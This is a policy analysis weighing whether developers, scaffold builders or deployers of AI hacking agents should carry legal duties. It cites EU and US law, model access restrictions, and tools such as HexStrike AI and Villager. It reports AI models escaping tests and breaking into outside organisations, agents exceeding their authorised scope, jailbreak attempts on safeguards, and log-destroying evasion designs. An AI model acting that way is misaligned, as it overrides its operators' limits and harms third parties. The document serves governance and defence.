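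The terms bind scaffold builders too. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the applicant's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished results. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

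Suppose Ferret, the hypothetical penetration-testing agent, ran on a Mythos model. The Lyon company could not sell the Rotterdam bank a subscription that let the bank's staff give Ferret instructions. With approval, the company could run Ferret itself and send the bank a report. The bank could apply for access for its own testers. A private contract would thus restrict the Lyon company far more than the AI Act does.

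Glasswing is good evidence that a developer can control access in this way, but weaker evidence that developers will do so without a legal duty. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If they did, one company's restrictions would protect people only for a short time.

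It also left a large decision to Anthropic's judgement. On 2 June, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for the general release of Mythos-level abilities. Ten days later, Fable 5 was already in public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that AISI, the US government and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

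A legal duty would also have to depend on a model's ability rather than its product name. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The verification programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

### California and New York

Two US states have also put the duty on the developer. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main definitions are worded almost identically in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

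Both define a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

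The laws deal with hacking under "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One qualifying kind of incident is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or the equivalent of a crime such as theft or extortion.

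This wording excludes many hacking agents. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code might not have qualified even if it had caused a billion dollars of damage, because people chose its targets and approved the main escalations. Neither law defines "meaningful". The EU Code of Practice has a broader category of cyber offence, which Gardhouse and colleagues read as covering help to malicious users.

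Under both laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for purposes that include "combination with other software", such as a scaffold. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer is therefore not exempt from its duties just because someone else wrote the scaffold.

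A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. Before or at release, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk, so the developer largely writes the standard it must meet. The US advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

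The states differ more on reporting and administration. After discovering a critical safety incident, developers have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and to share the cost of the office that oversees them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a computing threshold for large developers with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A California state department must recommend any changes to that state's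 definitions by 1 January 2027.

Congress has considered overriding both laws. A House draft from June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate the use of AI. In place of the frozen laws, licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

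Neither draft had become law by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that it was unclear what form federal AI policy would take after the midterm elections and that the states might move faster. Both drafts would change who supervises developers but keep the duty on them.

### Responsibility for every user

One objection is that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be responsible for the risks that all its users create. The same model can repair a spreadsheet and break into a server. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning skills, so a developer cannot simply leave that ability out. A strict duty might force the developer to sell everyone a model that is worse at programming. Many users of Fable 5 complained that its safeguards were too broad, which is some sign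 that this problem already exists.

Supporters can reply that a hazard obligation is narrower than the objection assumes and does not make the developer liable for every crime. The state laws apply only to very large harms, and they exclude information already public in a similar form. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the damage.

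The comparison with an ordinary tool also fails for hosted models. A company that sells a crowbar has no part in how the buyer uses it, but a company that hosts a model runs it every time an agent calls it, and can refuse. The division between Fable and Mythos shows that such a company can sell most of the general skill to the public while reserving the riskiest uses for people it has vetted. The objection remains strong against a duty with no clear limit, such as the one in Article 55.

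### What defenders lose

Any restriction that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from many defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners, or about one for every thousand defenders even if only 200,000 needed access.

The developer also decides which defenders to trust. An October version of Anthropic's terms lists possible grounds for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in Specialized Access reviews, so a European team that tests power grids may depend partly on officials in Washington for access.

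Those officials can also cut off access. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

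The main reply is that the restriction gave defenders time to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Wider access might not have sped up those repairs much. Anthropic says the models find so many flaws that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching them.

A developer can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 from August. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

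Access has also become cheaper. After credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40.

These measures help people who fix code more than people who test networks. A penetration tester has to direct an agent against a live system, so a list of suggested patches is no substitute. Testing firms still need individual approval, and Anthropic says high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. The burden on defenders has eased since April, but what remains falls more on testers.

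### Smaller models in strong scaffolds

A rule that covers only a few large developers can miss a less capable model that becomes dangerous inside a good scaffold. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but California and New York do not classify it as a frontier model. If the model were trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and its developer had $100 million in revenue, the state laws would require the developer to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not to have a safety framework.

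The thresholds are based on training computation and revenue, neither of which increases when someone builds a better scaffold. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in the opening findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

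Supporters of a developer duty can answer that the most capable models usually reach a dangerous ability first. Rules for their developers give everyone else some warning, and legislators can lower the thresholds as smaller models improve. The EU can also designate a model that falls below its threshold. But the warning may be short, since in August open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about seven months.

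Lower thresholds also weaken the argument that there are few developers to regulate. Each reduction brings in more developers, some with little money or expertise, and a regulator can no longer concentrate on four well-known companies. How far the thresholds would have to fall depends on how much ability a scaffold can add to a weaker model.

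## The case for placing the duty on the scaffold builder

The Lyon company that builds Ferret chooses to use a general model for penetration tests, and it decides which programs Ferret can run and when a person must approve an action. Its American model supplier may never see these decisions. Supporters of a builder duty argue that the decisions turn the model into a hacking agent, so whoever makes them should have to assess the danger.

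### Where text becomes action

A model's attack command does nothing until the scaffold runs it. Happe and Cito, who wrote the Cochise scaffold, call the scaffold layer the natural place to enforce safety constraints because every exchange between the agent and its environment goes through it. The scaffold can record each action the agent requests and hold it back until a person or a second model has checked it.

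Cochise runs and stores its logs on one machine and sends the agent's commands to another machine inside the target network. The agent therefore cannot rewrite its own settings or delete the record of what it did. The target network can also stay offline, since only the machine running Cochise has to connect to the model's provider.

A builder could give Ferret controls like these:

| Control | What the builder programs | How it can fail |
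|---|---|---|
| Target list | Ferret blocks any command aimed at an address outside an approved list | The user enters a false list, or a permitted machine passes the attack on to another |
| Narrow tools | The model can call named functions, such as a port scan, but has no open command line | Ferret misses flaws that need an unusual command |
| Approval | Ferret pauses before it exploits a weakness until a named person agrees | The person approves everything without reading it |
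| Separate log | Ferret copies every prompt, command and result to a machine the agent cannot reach | The user controls that machine and wipes it |

Safeguards inside a model depend on the model recognising a harmful request, and a user can try to persuade it that the request is harmless. A target list applies whatever explanation the user gives. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, likewise recommend "privilege minimization outside the generative model", meaning that software around the model should restrict what it can reach. They also think an agent's provider should begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The builder is better placed to write most of that list than a model developer who has never seen the agent.

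The scaffold also holds more of the context than the model does. Gardhouse and colleagues find that refusals and content filters work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm comes from a long sequence of actions. A scaffold that plans an attack stores the whole plan, while each call to the model may contain only a harmless-looking fragment, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The scaffold's builder could therefore add a check on the whole plan. This argument applies to builders who would comply with the duty, since the spies in that campaign had no reason to add such a check.

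These controls are weakest when the agent has an open command line. Happe and Cito write that the scaffold's available actions limit what an agent can do, but Cochise can run any command on the attacking machine. The scaffold can easily log these commands, but blocking the dangerous ones requires predicting what an arbitrary command will do. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI names open-ended code execution as a risk. A builder who wants firm limits probably has to accept a less capable agent.

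### The duty missing from the AI Act

Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only model providers must address misuse for cyberattacks. The gap is even wider for a penetration-testing agent like Ferret, because the AI Act's general cybersecurity duties for agent providers, in Article 15, apply to high-risk systems, and Ferret normally isn't one. Even if it were, Article 15 would mainly require Ferret to resist outsiders who try to take control of it, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. A customer who aims Ferret at someone else's network has not taken control of it in that sense.

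Legislators could extend Article 9 of the Act to hacking agents. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and to keep that assessment up to date. The Lyon company would then have a duty that other system providers will already have.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". This layer is the part of a scaffold that divides a job among agents, passes their results along and can pause for human approval. They also consider a new legal category for "base agents", general-purpose agents that other companies build into their own products. Whoever turned a model into such an agent would have duties like those in Articles 53 and 55, adapted to the agent's tools and the limits on its autonomy.

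The paper makes a good case for this category. Assessing a widely used agent once is cheaper than having every customer assess it. A scaffold can introduce risks that nobody examined when testing the model, and a model below the systemic-risk threshold may have had no risk assessment. Some agents, like Ferret, have uses outside the high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world.

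They nevertheless conclude that reform is not especially urgent. In their view, the core of the risk typically comes from the model, whose developer must already assess it, so a duty on agents would mostly repeat that work and burden small companies. They regard the base agent as a more theoretical than empirical category for now. Their proposals for the AI Act concern agents in high-risk uses, so they would not cover Ferret either. They also rely on related laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, to cover much of the remaining danger. This part of their argument is weak for hacking agents because those laws have other purposes.

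### Criminal law on hacking tools

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty whose parties include the United States and Japan, sets out an offence aimed at people who make or supply hacking tools. Article 7 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states other than Denmark to create a similar offence. Under the Directive, the maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison for cases that are not minor.

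Both apply to a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes such as illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused made, sold, obtained or distributed the program intending someone to use it for such a crime. The Convention also covers possession with the same intent, although countries may opt out of most of Article 6.

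The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Convention's explanatory report, the drafters decided against covering only tools made exclusively for crime because they thought this would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that could serve a crime, including lawful products. Article 6(2) excludes liability for tools meant for authorised testing or for protecting a system. Recital 16 of the Directive likewise says that even a tool particularly suited to crime may have a legitimate purpose, and it requires direct intent so that people who make tools for security testing are not treated as criminals.

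Ferret would not meet either test. The Lyon company designed it for authorised work and sells it to banks. If a customer uses it against a hospital, the customer commits a crime, but the company does not, even if it was careless, unless it intended that kind of use. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the German version of the offence in much the same way. On its reading, the program's maker must have had a criminal purpose that also shows outwardly, and it is not enough that the program is suitable for crime.

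An attacker who downloads a free scaffold and adds a module that encrypts victims' files may have "adapted" it primarily for crime. That would make the attacker guilty without making the scaffold's original author guilty.

Criminal law covers builders with bad intentions but not those who don't think about misuse. It does not require anyone to test an agent, restrict its targets or keep a log. Opponents of a new duty can point out that legislators deliberately protected makers of dual-use tools. A duty to add safeguards seems compatible with that protection if it does not treat the tool itself as suspect.

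### Export controls on intrusion software

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires exporters to get authorisation before sending listed dual-use items out of the EU. The list includes software "specially designed or modified" to generate, deliver, or command and control "intrusion software".

By definition, intrusion software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit that gets past a server's defences and runs the attacker's code would qualify. The controls apply to systems that produce and direct such software, as a hacking scaffold can.

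A general scaffold that can run any command for any purpose is not "specially designed" for intrusion. Ferret is harder to classify. A version that only scans for weaknesses should fall outside the list, but one with modules for building evasive exploits and controlling the machines they take over might fall inside it. The Lyon company would have to examine those functions before sending a copy to a customer in Singapore. It can supply the Rotterdam bank without an export licence because the sale stays within the EU. If the Singapore customer only used Ferret remotely, on a server in Lyon, the company might not have exported any software.

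Open-source scaffolds are mostly exempt from these controls. The software controls do not apply to programs "in the public domain", which in this regulation means programs that people can pass on without restriction. An ordinary open-source licence normally meets that test. The regulation also exempts vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from its controls on intrusion-software technology, because defenders need to share details of attacks across borders.

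A licensing authority can refuse an export before any harm occurs, so export controls come closer to a hazard obligation than criminal law does. But they regulate where software goes, not what safeguards it has. They also put more pressure on a company that sells to identifiable customers than on someone who publishes the same code for everyone.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software. Hacker and Holweg note that the Act can cover agents sold as products, and that its main obligations will apply from 11 December 2027.

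The Act concerns a product's own security. A manufacturer must supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings and fix flaws that appear later. These requirements are useful because Ferret may hold a bank's passwords and a list of its weak points, and the Lyon company might be in breach if an outsider could break into Ferret and steal that information. But the requirements don't cover a customer who uses Ferret to break into a competitor, because the product has then worked as designed.

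Two of the requirements are somewhat more relevant to the problem. A product must minimise its negative effects on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks, so the company might have to slow Ferret's scans to avoid crashing a server. The product must also record relevant internal activity, but users can opt out of this, as an attacker presumably would.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It can also exclude a purely hosted service, so whether it applies to the Lyon company would depend on whether customers installed any of Ferret's software. The Act should make Ferret harder to hack, but it gives people almost no protection from being hacked with Ferret.

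### HexStrike AI and Villager

HexStrike AI is an open-source scaffold that connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security programs. The user can give a general instruction, and the software turns it into calls to particular tools and retries failed steps. Its website presents it as a framework for security testing. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* reported that within about a month of its release on the code-sharing site GitHub, users had starred (bookmarked) it more than 1,800 times and other developers had made over 400 copies.

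In September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* warned that criminals had adopted HexStrike AI. Citrix had just disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that manages traffic into company networks. Over the next 12 hours, Check Point saw people in underground forums discussing how to attack NetScaler with HexStrike AI. Some claimed it cut the work from days to under ten minutes, and some offered to sell lists of vulnerable devices they said they had found with it.

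This is stronger evidence that attackers were interested in HexStrike AI than that they used it in attacks. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, and Check Point does not tie any particular break-in to the tool. The ten-minute figure comes from the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* refers to abuse in its headline, but its text describes "chatter" on the dark web.

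Google has better evidence because it could see what some attackers typed. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes how APT31, a hacking group based in China, posed as a security researcher trying out HexStrike's tools. The group had Google's Gemini model analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States. Google disabled the assets connected with this activity and does not report a successful break-in.

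Google also tracked the suspected China-linked actor that used HexStrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the actor targeted an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The added memory system kept a map of possible points of attack, so the agent could switch between scanning tools on its own. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. Google documents use against real targets but does not say whether the actor broke in.

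The evidence on Villager is thinner. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes it as a scaffold that combines DeepSeek models with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. Cyberspike, a group linked to a Chinese company, released Villager in July 2025 on the Python Package Index, a public library of free code. Villager had 10,030 downloads within two months, but that count does not show who installed it or what they did with it.

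Regalado and Rousseau, who work for the AI security company Straiker, say Villager is already in use "in the wild". Their evidence is that copies appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload files to check them for malware. An upload shows only that someone had the file, and the article names no victim. Most of the concern is a prediction that criminals will widely adopt Villager, as they did the commercial testing tool Cobalt Strike. The Hacker News (2025) also reported the danger as a possibility.

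Villager's design is more suspicious than its download figures. It runs hacking tools in temporary environments called containers, which delete themselves and their logs after 24 hours. Regalado and Rousseau call this forensic evasion. An earlier Cyberspike product included AsyncRAT, a well-known program for taking remote control of computers, and could record keystrokes and hijack webcams. A prosecutor could use all this as evidence of Villager's primary purpose. But Cyberspike presented its products as tools for security testing, and disposable containers are common in ordinary software, so proving criminal intent would be difficult.

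A hazard obligation would avoid that problem. Cochise saves a full record on a separate machine, while Villager is designed to destroy its record. A rule requiring builders to preserve logs would prohibit Villager's design without requiring proof of its builders' intent.

### Cheap to rewrite

Anyone can remove a safeguard from code they have downloaded. If HexStrike AI required a list of approved targets, an attacker could delete the check. Writing a new scaffold is not much harder. Cochise's core is tiny, and Happe and Cito count only 1,822 to 9,100 lines in the cores of three other penetration-testing scaffolds. Current coding models can write programs of that size, so a ban on one scaffold would probably not stop a determined group from getting another.

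Happe and Cito also say, however, that malicious actors typically use ready-made offensive tools rather than build their own. They mean this as reassurance about publishing Cochise, but it suggests that the safeguards in a popular scaffold could matter. In both cases that Google documented, state-linked hackers used free scaffolds, though they could presumably have written their own. But the group behind the Claude Code campaign built its own. Safeguards in published scaffolds would probably slow less skilled attackers more than state groups, and the delay will shrink as coding models improve.

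The objection is much weaker when the builder hosts the agent, because a customer who reaches Ferret through a website cannot delete a check that runs on the Lyon company's server. The check could also limit unintended harm, such as when the agent goes outside the agreed network, and restrict what a thief could do with a stolen customer account.

### Volunteers and commercial builders

HexStrike AI is mainly the work of one researcher. A full risk assessment like the one Article 55 requires would be far beyond most people who write free security software in their spare time. Some would stop publishing, and others might publish anonymously, which would make it harder to reach them about a flaw. The AI Act's open-source exemption already reflects part of this concern.

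Legislators could answer it by placing the duty only on commercial builders. A company like the one in Lyon could have to:

- test the finished agent on realistic networks before release and after major changes;
- supply it with target limits and logging switched on;
- check who its customers are;
- tell the model developer when a new version can do substantially more damage.

A law could hold builders that use other models, including open-weight ones, to terms like those Anthropic sets for products built on Mythos. To protect small firms, the law could base the amount of required testing on what the agent can do, so a simple port scanner would need little more than a short written assessment.

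"Commercial" would need a careful definition, because Villager was free to download but its makers had also sold a security product. The AI Act's concept of "placing on the market" would handle this reasonably well, since it covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. Enforcing the rule against a Chinese company with no current website would be harder.

The larger problem is that an exemption for volunteers would probably cover HexStrike AI, the scaffold with the best evidence of use by attackers. A duty on commercial builders alone could make the professional market safer while doing little about free tools. Extending the duty to volunteers would apply it to more tools, but anyone could keep sharing old copies.

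### Tools that defenders need

Defenders and attackers use the same scaffolds for the same tasks. A rule against scaffolds that exploit weaknesses would ban penetration testing by AI agents, including the university test in which ARTEMIS found flaws that the IT staff could then fix.

Controls in the scaffold can hinder defenders less than refusals by the model. An authorised test and a crime may use identical commands, so a model that blocks the technique blocks both. A target list restricts only where the agent can use the technique. Professional testers normally work from a written list of permitted addresses and need records for their final report, so target lists and logging should be little burden to them. Testers imitating an attacker who hides their tracks can still erase traces on the target while keeping their own log elsewhere, as Cochise does.

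Customer checks are a heavier burden, especially for students and independent researchers who have no company behind them. Approval steps also slow an agent down, which matters if it is meant to test how quickly defenders react.

A target list also works only if it is accurate. The Lyon company could make the customer prove control of a public website by placing a special file on the server. It has no test that simple for thousands of machines inside a private network, some of which may belong to suppliers or tenants. Ferret can block every address not on the list, but the company usually has to trust the bank about which addresses belong on it.

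## The case for placing the duty on the deployer

Before the Rotterdam bank runs Ferret, it can check whether it has permission to attack each machine. Ferret's builder in Lyon usually has to take the bank's word for it, and the American model developer may not know that a test is happening. The owner's permission can be all that distinguishes a penetration test from a crime, since Ferret may run the same commands in both. People who want the law to regulate use argue that it should place the duty on whoever chooses the agent's targets, because that person is best placed to know whether the owner has agreed.

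### Motors, hammers and emails

The argument for placing the duty on the deployer was prominent in the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, from Brookings, explains that the bill put duties only on developers who trained models with very large and costly amounts of computing power. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, objected in TIME that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology when it should have regulated applications. Ng wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Likewise, a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its products to hack into a bank.

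*Artificial Intelligence*, a policy page from the California Chamber of Commerce, proposes requiring "certain best practices", prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). A year later the state passed SB 53, which still puts the duty on developers.

France, Germany and Italy had made a similar case in the EU in November 2023. They argued in a joint paper, reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They wanted a code of conduct for the developers of foundation models (roughly, what the AI Act calls general-purpose models), with sanctions only after repeated breaches. The final Act nevertheless includes binding rules for models.

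Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI with a hammer. The law punishes people who use hammers to hurt others, but it has no special rules for making hammers. Similarly, Perault says, American law regulated the browsers and websites built on the internet's basic protocols, but not the protocols themselves. Perault argues that rules for model developers would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. Perault works for a16z, an investment firm with a financial interest in light rules for start-ups, though that does not make the argument wrong.

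*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model often lacks the context to tell whether its output will be used for harm. A phishing email is often an ordinary email with a link to a harmful page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Hacking commands raise the same problem, because the permission that makes them lawful is in a contract the model cannot verify.

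Narayanan and Kapoor assign some responsibility to parties other than the deployer. They want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners, and they want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket rules for or against putting them there are unhelpful.

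Ng and Perault mainly want to punish or prohibit harmful conduct, whereas a hazard obligation would apply to deployers before anyone was harmed. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for damage but objects to treating liability as a reason not to regulate. Whether punishment is enough depends on which deployers existing offences cover.

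### When a break-in is a crime

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which also contains the offence for hacking tools, requires member states to punish four kinds of attack if they are intentional and "without right". States need not punish minor cases.

| Offence | What the attacker does | How someone might commit it with Ferret |
|---|---|---|
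| Illegal access (Article 3) | Enters all or part of a system by getting past a security measure | Ferret guesses a password and logs in |
| Illegal system interference (Article 4) | Seriously hinders or interrupts a system by sending, changing or blocking data | Ferret floods a payment server until it stops |
| Illegal data interference (Article 5) | Deletes, damages, alters or blocks data | Ferret changes a customer's record |
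| Illegal interception (Article 6) | Captures private transmissions by technical means | Ferret collects passwords as they cross a network |

The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison, the same as for hacking tools. For the two interference offences, it must be at least five years if the attack causes serious damage, hits critical infrastructure or is carried out by a criminal organisation. The Directive also requires states to punish attempted interference, but not attempted access, so a failed break-in may be an offence in some countries but not others.

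None of this depends on the attacker's tools, so someone who deliberately uses Ferret to attack a hospital without permission is as guilty as someone who types the commands by hand.

Under Article 2(d), conduct is "without right" if neither the owner nor another right holder of all or part of the system has authorised it, or if national law does not permit it. Recital 17 states that the Directive imposes no criminal liability on a person whom a company assigns to test its security, or on a person who does not know that the access was unauthorised.

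### Permission and scope

Professional testers get permission in writing. The contract, or the "rules of engagement" attached to it, normally lists the addresses and applications that the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. It also gives the dates, the forbidden techniques and the person to call if something breaks.

Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. The Rotterdam bank can authorise an attack on its own servers but not on its payment processor, even if the two networks are connected and the bank has a password for both. An American appeals court took a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Mondaq's summary, a platform's operator can revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against the AI firm Perplexity, over its Comet application, raised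 the question of whose permission counts for an AI agent.

The law is less clear when a tester has permission for part of a system and goes beyond it. Recital 17 says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a criminal case. A tester who runs a scan an hour after the agreed period could cite that recital, but the argument is much weaker for one who knowingly breaks into a server the contract excludes, because the owner never authorised access to it.

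Agents make it easier to exceed the scope by accident. A human tester who finds a password for a supplier's portal will usually recognise that the portal belongs to somebody else. Ferret might treat the password as the next step towards its goal. Alston & Bird (2026), a US law firm, warns that an agent with no malicious purpose may exceed its authorised scope in pursuing its assigned goal. The deployer therefore has to enforce the contract's limits through settings that the agent cannot override.

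### What a deployer could owe in advance

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the deployer as the party with "perhaps the greatest ability to control AI agents in deployment". The deployer's choices about tools, permissions and the operating environment shape what the agent does. They find it concerning that the AI Act requires so little of deployers. Even for high-risk systems, the only deployer duties they consider relevant to performance are logging and monitoring, and the main duty on misuse is to take measures to follow the system's instructions for use. These duties come from Article 26, which covers high-risk systems, so they don't normally apply to someone who runs a hacking agent.

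Gardhouse and colleagues credit model developers with more leverage over malicious users. Their remark about deployers concerns agents that fail to perform as intended. A duty on deployers should therefore work better against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

For hacking agents, legislators could require a deployer to:

- get written permission for every target from someone entitled to give it;
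- restrict the agent to those targets and give it only the passwords that the test needs;
- name a person who supervises the run and can stop it;
- log what the agent does, keep the log for a fixed period and review it after the run.

Lawyers already routinely advise companies to do much of this. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a longer version of the Alston & Bird advisory, recommends that companies track their use of AI, set clear guardrails, keep records and practise responding to incidents.

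Some deployers also have related duties under other EU laws. According to Steptoe, another law firm, organisations in essential or important sectors may have to include their agents in the risk management that the NIS2 Directive requires, and banks may have to account for them under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Those laws mainly concern the resilience of the organisation's own systems and services, so they offer less protection to a third party whose server the agent attacks by mistake.

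Enforcement would be difficult because, going by Anthropic's estimate of who needs advanced cyber tools, there could be hundreds of thousands of deployers. A regulator could not inspect them all in advance, so it would probably check permissions and logs mostly after a complaint or an accident. The duty could still change what companies do beforehand if they expect to be asked for the records.

### A careful security firm

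Suppose a security firm in Antwerp uses Ferret to test the Rotterdam bank under a signed contract. The firm's testers would lose their careers if a court convicted them of hacking. The threat of punishment works well here because the firm is easy to find and has little trouble staying within the law.

The firm's directors also have a reason to supervise their staff. Under Article 10 of the Directive, a company can be liable if poor supervision by someone in a leading position allowed a person under its authority to commit an offence for the company's benefit. If a tester deliberately broke into the bank's competitor to win the firm new business, both the tester and the firm could face penalties.

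A preventive duty would change little about the firm's conduct, since it already checks permission and keeps logs. The duty would help mainly by stopping rivals from offering cheaper tests with no supervision. Its cost depends on how strictly legislators define supervision. Constant watching, as in the university test, makes sense for an experiment, but requiring it for every routine scan would remove much of the saving from using an agent. Requiring only that someone be on call and approve risky steps would cost much less.

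### A careless company

Suppose a retailer in Hamburg starts Ferret on its own network on a Friday evening, sets no target limits and sends everyone home. Ferret finds a stored password for a delivery company's system, logs in and disrupts the delivery company's work all weekend.

Nobody at the retailer, including the employee who started Ferret, meant to break into the delivery company, so there is probably no offence under the Directive. Article 10 does not change this, because it requires an offence by a person and Ferret is not a person. The Directive sets only minimum rules, so member states can adopt stricter laws.

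Other countries have the same difficulty. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in UK law over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies were running their own models, so each was both developer and user. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau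 would pursue people who created models in order to commit crimes.

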